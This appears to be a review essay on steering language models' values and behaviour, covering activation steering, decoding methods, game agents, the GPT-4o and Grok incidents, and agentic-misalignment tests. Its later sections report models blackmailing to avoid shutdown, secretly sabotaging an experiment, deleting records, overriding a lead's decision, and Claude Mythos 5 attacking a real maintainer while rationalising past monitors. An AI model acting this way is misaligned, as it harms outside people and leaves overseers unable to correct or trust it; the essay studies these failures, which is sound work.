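It is hard to explain why steering in some directions made the text break down and steering in others did not. Steering towards security damaged the text of all three models. In the other conflict, Qwen's text broke down when it was steered towards power, but the Llama models' text broke down when they were steered towards universalism, which they already favoured. Steering the smaller Llama model towards universalism with CAA reduced its coherence to about 24. A developer who tested the Llama models only by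 steering them towards power would have missed this problem.

### Why stronger steering costs fluency

Raising the steering strength α doesn't reliably produce a larger change in values. Liscio and colleagues used CAA to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards security at three strengths. Coherence fell from 90 at α = 3 to 29 at α = 4 and 12 at α = 5. The average value score barely changed between α = 4 and α = 5, from −0.33 to −0.35. For Qwen steered towards power, the average shift was smaller at α = 5 than at α = 3.

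Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, provide mathematics that helps to explain this. They add the vector just before the model's last step, which converts activations into word scores. For a small vector, the KL divergence at each word is approximately

½ × variance of the changes in word scores,

where each word counts in proportion to its original probability. Suppose two words are equally likely, and a vector raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance is 0.01 and the divergence about 0.005. A vector ten times as long would multiply the estimate by 100, to 0.5. (The exact figure is 0.33, because the approximation gets worse for large changes.) The benefit of a small vector grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the distortion grows with the square of its length.

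A vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. A vector of any length would leave the text unchanged if it raised every word's score equally. Limiting a vector's length is therefore a crude way to limit the damage it does.

Entesari and colleagues' method, MISVO, penalises the estimated divergence instead. It gives each position in the response its own vector, samples a batch of responses, scores them with a reward model, and adjusts the vectors to raise the reward minus the penalty. It repeats this 16 or 32 times and returns the best response. This takes a lot of compute because the method needs 256 or 1,024 responses per prompt.

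In a test on 100 Reddit questions with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO reached an average reward of 9.60 at a measured divergence of 48. Steering without a penalty reached 9.31 at a divergence of 162, and best-of-256 reached 8.89. Penalising the vector's length kept the divergence below 1, but the reward was only 8.39. MISVO is "minimally invasive" only compared with unpenalised steering, since best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most 4.5, although that figure isn't strictly comparable with MISVO's 48.

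Across four models and two tasks, answering Reddit questions and writing short programs, MISVO had or tied for the highest average reward in six of seven comparisons with best-of-N and another steering method. It beat best-of-N by 0.4 to 1.0 points on the Reddit questions. But in both tasks, the measure that guided the search also determined the final score, so these gains mainly concern the optimisation gap.

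### Better results on safety and honesty

Steering looks more successful in tests where one direction is clearly right. Chen and colleagues, whose warning about inconsistent steering appeared earlier, developed the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT). They train a separate module to detect from the base model's activations whether the response is becoming harmful. The module converts the result into five to ten "bridge tokens", artificial words that the base model can attend to after the prompt, and updates them as the model generates text.

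The table shows results on HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests. The first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded. The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts ordinary text, so an increase suggests that the model has become less fluent. ITI and RE-Control change activations directly.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 67.0%; 6.7 | 77.2%; 5.6 |
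| System prompt | 37.0%; 6.9 | 38.8%; 5.7 |
| DPO training | 25.5%; 9.2 | 35.5%; 8.3 |
| ITI | 28.7%; 11.0 | 34.4%; 10.3 |
| RE-Control | 30.5%; 9.5 | 28.7%; 8.8 |
| SVGT | 18.5%; 7.3 | 17.2%; 5.5 |

If the target is zero successful attacks, SVGT closed 72% of the gap for Llama and 78% for Mistral. The system prompt closed 45% and 50%, and barely raised perplexity. On GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, the prompt closed only 3%, presumably because GPT-2 can't follow instructions well.

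SVGT's design also seems to avoid some of the damage from adding vectors. When Chen and colleagues added the module's correction directly to the Llama model's activations, perplexity rose to 10.3, compared with 7.3 for bridge tokens, and the responses were more harmful. Those harmfulness scores came from SVGT's own judge, so HarmBench is the better test of safety. However, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the module would block harmless ones. The module also made responses take 52–65% longer.

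A developer can amplify the effect of a prompt instead of training a module. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) observed in *PromptCD* that a prompt often changes a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In one example, they told a Llama 2 model that the official language of France is English and asked a question that depended on this invented fact. A prompt to rely on the supplied information raised the score for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but the model still answered "French", which scored 17.6.

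PromptCD runs the model with two opposite prompts, one asking for the desired behaviour and one asking for its opposite. It scores each candidate word by

log-probability under the positive prompt − γ × log-probability under the negative prompt.

Like Alignment-Aware Decoding, it rules out implausible words, in this case those that are implausible under the positive prompt. In the example, suppose that "French" leads "English" by 7.1 points under the negative prompt, as it did before the positive prompt was added. Under the positive prompt it leads by only 0.5 points, so even γ = 0.1 puts "English" first.

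On SafeEdit, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, PromptCD raised the share of safe responses considerably:

| Model | Safe responses before | With PromptCD | Gap to 100% closed | Fluency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 40.6% | 96.7% | 94% | 7.0, 7.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.2% | 95.3% | 95% | 7.5, 6.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 9.9% | 38.7% | 32% | 7.7, 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 17.6% | 76.0% | 71% | 8.0, 6.4 |

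Honesty was harder to improve. An instruction can make a model more cautious but can't supply facts the model lacks. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, PromptCD closed 13% of the gap to a perfect score for Llama 2, 25% for Llama 3 and 15% for Qwen.

The safety comparison doesn't include the positive prompt by itself, so it doesn't show how much the subtraction adds. A test of whether models follow supplied information over their own memory does show this. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2's answers that matched the supplied information rose from 43% to 75% with the better of two ordinary prompts, and to 76% with PromptCD. For Mistral, the figures were 46%, 73% and 86%. The prompt alone accounted for most of the improvement for both models.

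Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, amplify an instruction in a similar way, but more strongly when GPT-4.1 gives an ordinary response a lower rating out of 100. Across eight models, wins exceeded losses by an average of 64 percentage points for helpfulness, 30 for honesty and 11.5 for harmlessness. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so any bias in its judgements would have affected both the amplification and the results. The averages for helpfulness and honesty exclude cases of gibberish, and excluding them made a large difference for some models. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the margin for helpful answers to potentially harmful questions was 60 points without those cases and 8 with them.

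### What a single answer leaves out

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked which values a prompt can change and which need retraining. They converted models' answers to survey questions into scores for Schwartz's ten values. For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they looked for the least resource-intensive intervention that changed each score by more than a threshold. The options, from least to most intensive, were a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and full retraining.

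The study first assigned an intervention to each of the 20 combinations of model and value, then checked the assignments on a second dataset. The two datasets agreed in 14 cases. Most of the disagreements arose because a prompt worked better than expected. On the second dataset, prompts were sufficient in 17 of the 20 cases, all except tradition in both models and security in Llama.

Tradition is the only value that consistently resisted prompts. The researchers classify power as needing fine-tuning, which contradicts their report that a prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. Step-by-step reasoning made the models 10–14% less responsive to prompts about economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to prompts about risk.

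These results can be reconciled with those of Liscio and colleagues, who found steering against a model's preference unreliable. Zhang and colleagues measured separate answers to survey questions, and crossing their threshold shows only that a score moved, not that it reached the intended value or stayed there. In Liscio and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt also moved the smaller Llama model towards power at first, so a test that ended after three turns would have recorded a success.

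A one-turn test would also have left out the user's resistance, because the first message was the same in every condition. That resistance can greatly change how much of the gap is closed. When a system prompt steered Qwen towards self-direction and the user argued for security, the score was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40. In both cases the average over all ten turns still favoured self-direction and so did not show the decline.

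Only part of that decline was a loss of steering. Qwen's score fell by 1.96 with the system prompt, but it also fell by 1.18 when the user argued for security and the assistant was not steered. A fair measure would compare steered and unsteered conversations at each turn. Fading is also not inevitable, since the smaller Llama model's score stayed between 0.55 and 0.83 throughout the same test.

Liscio and colleagues didn't establish why the effect of prompts fades. One possible reason is that a system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, while CAA adds its vector throughout. Their conversations had only ten turns and one simulated user, and real users may be more persuasive or less consistent.

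### Steering agents in text-based games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games in which players make a series of choices between actions such as lying, stealing or helping someone. Labels on the actions show which ones are harmful. The researchers trained a separate agent, not a chatbot, for each of ten games to score as many points as possible.

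They also trained classifiers to predict whether an action involves a particular kind of harm, such as killing or deception, with an average accuracy of 89%. Test-time policy shaping combines the two sets of probabilities:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability,

where the classifier gives higher probabilities to actions that look harmless. If the agent would attack 90% of the time and the classifier gives attacking 10%, α = 0.5 produces 50%. Because the formula averages probabilities, α = 0.5 can never reduce an action to less than half its original probability. The multiplication in the tilted distribution has no such floor.

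The points column shows points as a percentage of the total available. The other columns show ethical violations and power-seeking relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100. The "artificial conscience" is an earlier method that penalises harmful actions during training. The ideal filter uses the true labels to avoid harm.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
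| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Ideal filter | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

With the ideal filter as the target, policy shaping at α = 0.5 closed 78% of the gap in violations, and the artificial conscience closed 71%. But policy shaping lost about 80% of the points that the original agent had gained over random play, while the artificial conscience lost only 11%. At α = 1, the agent ignores the game's rewards and scores no better than random play. An agent can learn through training to win with less harm, whereas the classifier rates each action without accounting for what it makes possible later. The guidance for multi-stage tasks discussed earlier has the same limitation.

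The figures for policy shaping are averages over agents that each avoided one kind of harm. Steering against killing, for example, reduced killing from 162 to 101 at α = 0.5 and to 50 at α = 1. Reducing one harm could increase another, because the games often offer a milder offence as the alternative. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more.

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the method, steering agents trained with the artificial conscience towards harmful actions. Deception, killing and intentional harm rose almost to the levels of the agents trained only for points.

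## Evidence from deployed systems and pre-release tests

The steering experiments above mostly used small models and simulated users. Companies also adjust systems that millions of people use, and a few have described cases where those systems didn't behave as intended. These models are much stronger and their behaviour has real consequences, but the companies often changed several things at once and chose what to disclose. Simulated deployments give researchers more control, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

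### A stopgap for GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour already had a section against such sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

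OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI meant the new prompt to remove "much of the negative impact quickly", but gives no figure for how much it removed. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy to compare against, and the rollback began less than a day after the prompt changed. OpenAI's decision to replace the model suggests that it didn't consider the prompt sufficient, although it might have wanted the old model back even if the prompt worked well.

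The original prompt may also have been part of the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and then "found an antidote". Willison compared two versions of the prompt that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. If the leaked text is genuine, some of Sunday night's improvement may have come from removing a bad instruction, and that part would be only weak evidence that a good instruction can correct a badly trained model.

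OpenAI attributes the sycophancy mostly to training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Only some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

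GPT‑4o's sycophancy was a specification gap in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward signals would probably not have helped, because it would have favoured the same flattering responses, as it did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

### Three lines in Grok's instructions

In July 2025, instructions added at run time made the chatbot Grok behave much worse. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July it began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that a software update the night before had mistakenly added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was using. The outdated instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the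 replies.

xAI experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible and identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, but a reply that reflects the tone of a thread full of hateful posts will itself be hateful. Grok followed its instructions closely, so the failure was in the instructions. The leaked GPT-4o prompt contained a similar instruction to match the user's tone.

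xAI's search for the responsible lines is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment in either episode, but the statement gives no rates, and other changes overlapped. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk gave a different emphasis, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

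Both episodes became public because millions of people could see the failure. A company that quietly fixes a fault with a better prompt has little reason to publicise it. So although the two cases show that a few lines of text can change a strong model's behaviour considerably, they can't show how often such changes succeed.

### Instructions in simulated workplaces

Simulations let researchers study more serious failures without harming anyone. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's systems. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Explicit instructions against these harmful acts made them less frequent but did not stop them.

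In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead tells the agent that the decision is final and restricts its right to post about it.

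Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run it replaced the data for the intervention with zeros, so that the job appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Eleven other models interfered secretly only once in a combined 220 runs. However, many of them openly blocked or altered the work without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 13 of 20 runs.

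Every run included the project lead's decision, so these rates show that a clear instruction can fail but not how much it helps. They are also a poor basis for ranking models, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test.

In another scenario, following instructions was the problem. A company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help him close his business. The model sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then deleted a file's record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. In a different run, GPT-5.5 passed information from the founder's files to the lawyer and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Stricter obedience would have prevented the disclosures in the second run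 but not the concealment in the first.

### Replaying an attack by Claude Mythos 5

In the most informative case from 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

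In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The test conditions were unusual. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also set up the challenge incorrectly, so it had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering because, in UK AISI's words, "it was not clear that such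 instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

Mythos 5 might have attacked because it lacked information about its target, or because nobody had forbidden the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested both possibilities by replaying the incident. During a long task, an agent's history can outgrow its context window, so the software replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it in three ways:

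- They added a few statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet connection was real.
- They added 16 such statements.
- They added the 16 statements and a section that said not to attack.

Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses of websites and tools. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

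With about four factual statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. The explicit prohibition reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. If the target is no attacks, the prohibition closed 88% of the gap and the factual statements closed none of it. With so few samples, the true attack rate with the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

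These figures may not apply to an ordinary system prompt. The researchers put the prohibition in the agent's running summary, where it contradicted other statements, but a developer would normally put such a rule in the system or user prompt. The result still suggests that UK AISI's missing instruction mattered, and that describing the situation accurately is a poor substitute for stating what the model may not do.

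The model's reasoning helps explain why the facts had so little effect. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and often on bad evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They describe this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

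Evaluators can also supply the false premise themselves. In four other incidents Anthropic has described, Claude was working on cybersecurity tests from one outside partner. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. The instructions therefore gave it a false reason to treat real targets as harmless.

Since Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, a developer might add a check that asks the model whether each risky action is harmful and out of scope, and blocks the action if the model answers yes. This would have stopped many of the replayed attacks. It would probably have missed the original one, because without the added statements Mythos 5 usually didn't judge the attack to be both harmful and out of scope. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has a similar weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues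 note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

The behaviour appeared in more than one model and more than one incident. The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model made no attempt, they examined its reasoning to find the main explanation.

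| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
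| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles and might attack more often if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### Whether retraining does better

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether this is because retraining improved their alignment or because they are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. In replays of the original incident, which began with the attack already under way, Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued it.

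Experiments with different training data show more clearly what carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the kind of misbehaviour found in *Agentic Misalignment*. They retrained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last column treats a misbehaviour rate of zero as the target.

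| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% | – |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% | 32% |
| The same, written with extra instructions | about 30 million | 3% | 86% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% | 95–100% |

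Training on the first set of examples closed less than a third of the gap, even though the model behaved well in all of them. To make better examples, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for a choice. Prompting changed the model's behaviour temporarily, and training made much of that change permanent. These results don't show how well the same instructions would have worked if left in the prompt.

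The advice examples also relied on adjustment at inference time. Claude drafted each response with an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, then rewrote the draft to follow the relevant passage more closely. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before training.

Good scores on the three scenarios could still be misleading. Training on scenarios similar to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the visible misbehaviour without removing much of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude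 Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training.

The advice examples carried over better. In them a user faces the dilemma, while in the test the model itself faces one and can act. Even so, training on them produced the best overall result on the audit. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. In a separate experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, closing 71% of the gap, even though these texts looked nothing like the test.

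Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to gaps in the training data. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that uses tools. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training reduced misbehaviour substantially, even when the model didn't need the tools.

Examples of good behaviour are also open to different interpretations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of their intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed.

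Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. The Mythos 5 replays are consistent with this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they knew too little about its training to test this. If they are right, a developer who compares an adjusted model with a retrained one only by asking questions will overestimate how well the retrained model behaves when it acts on its own.
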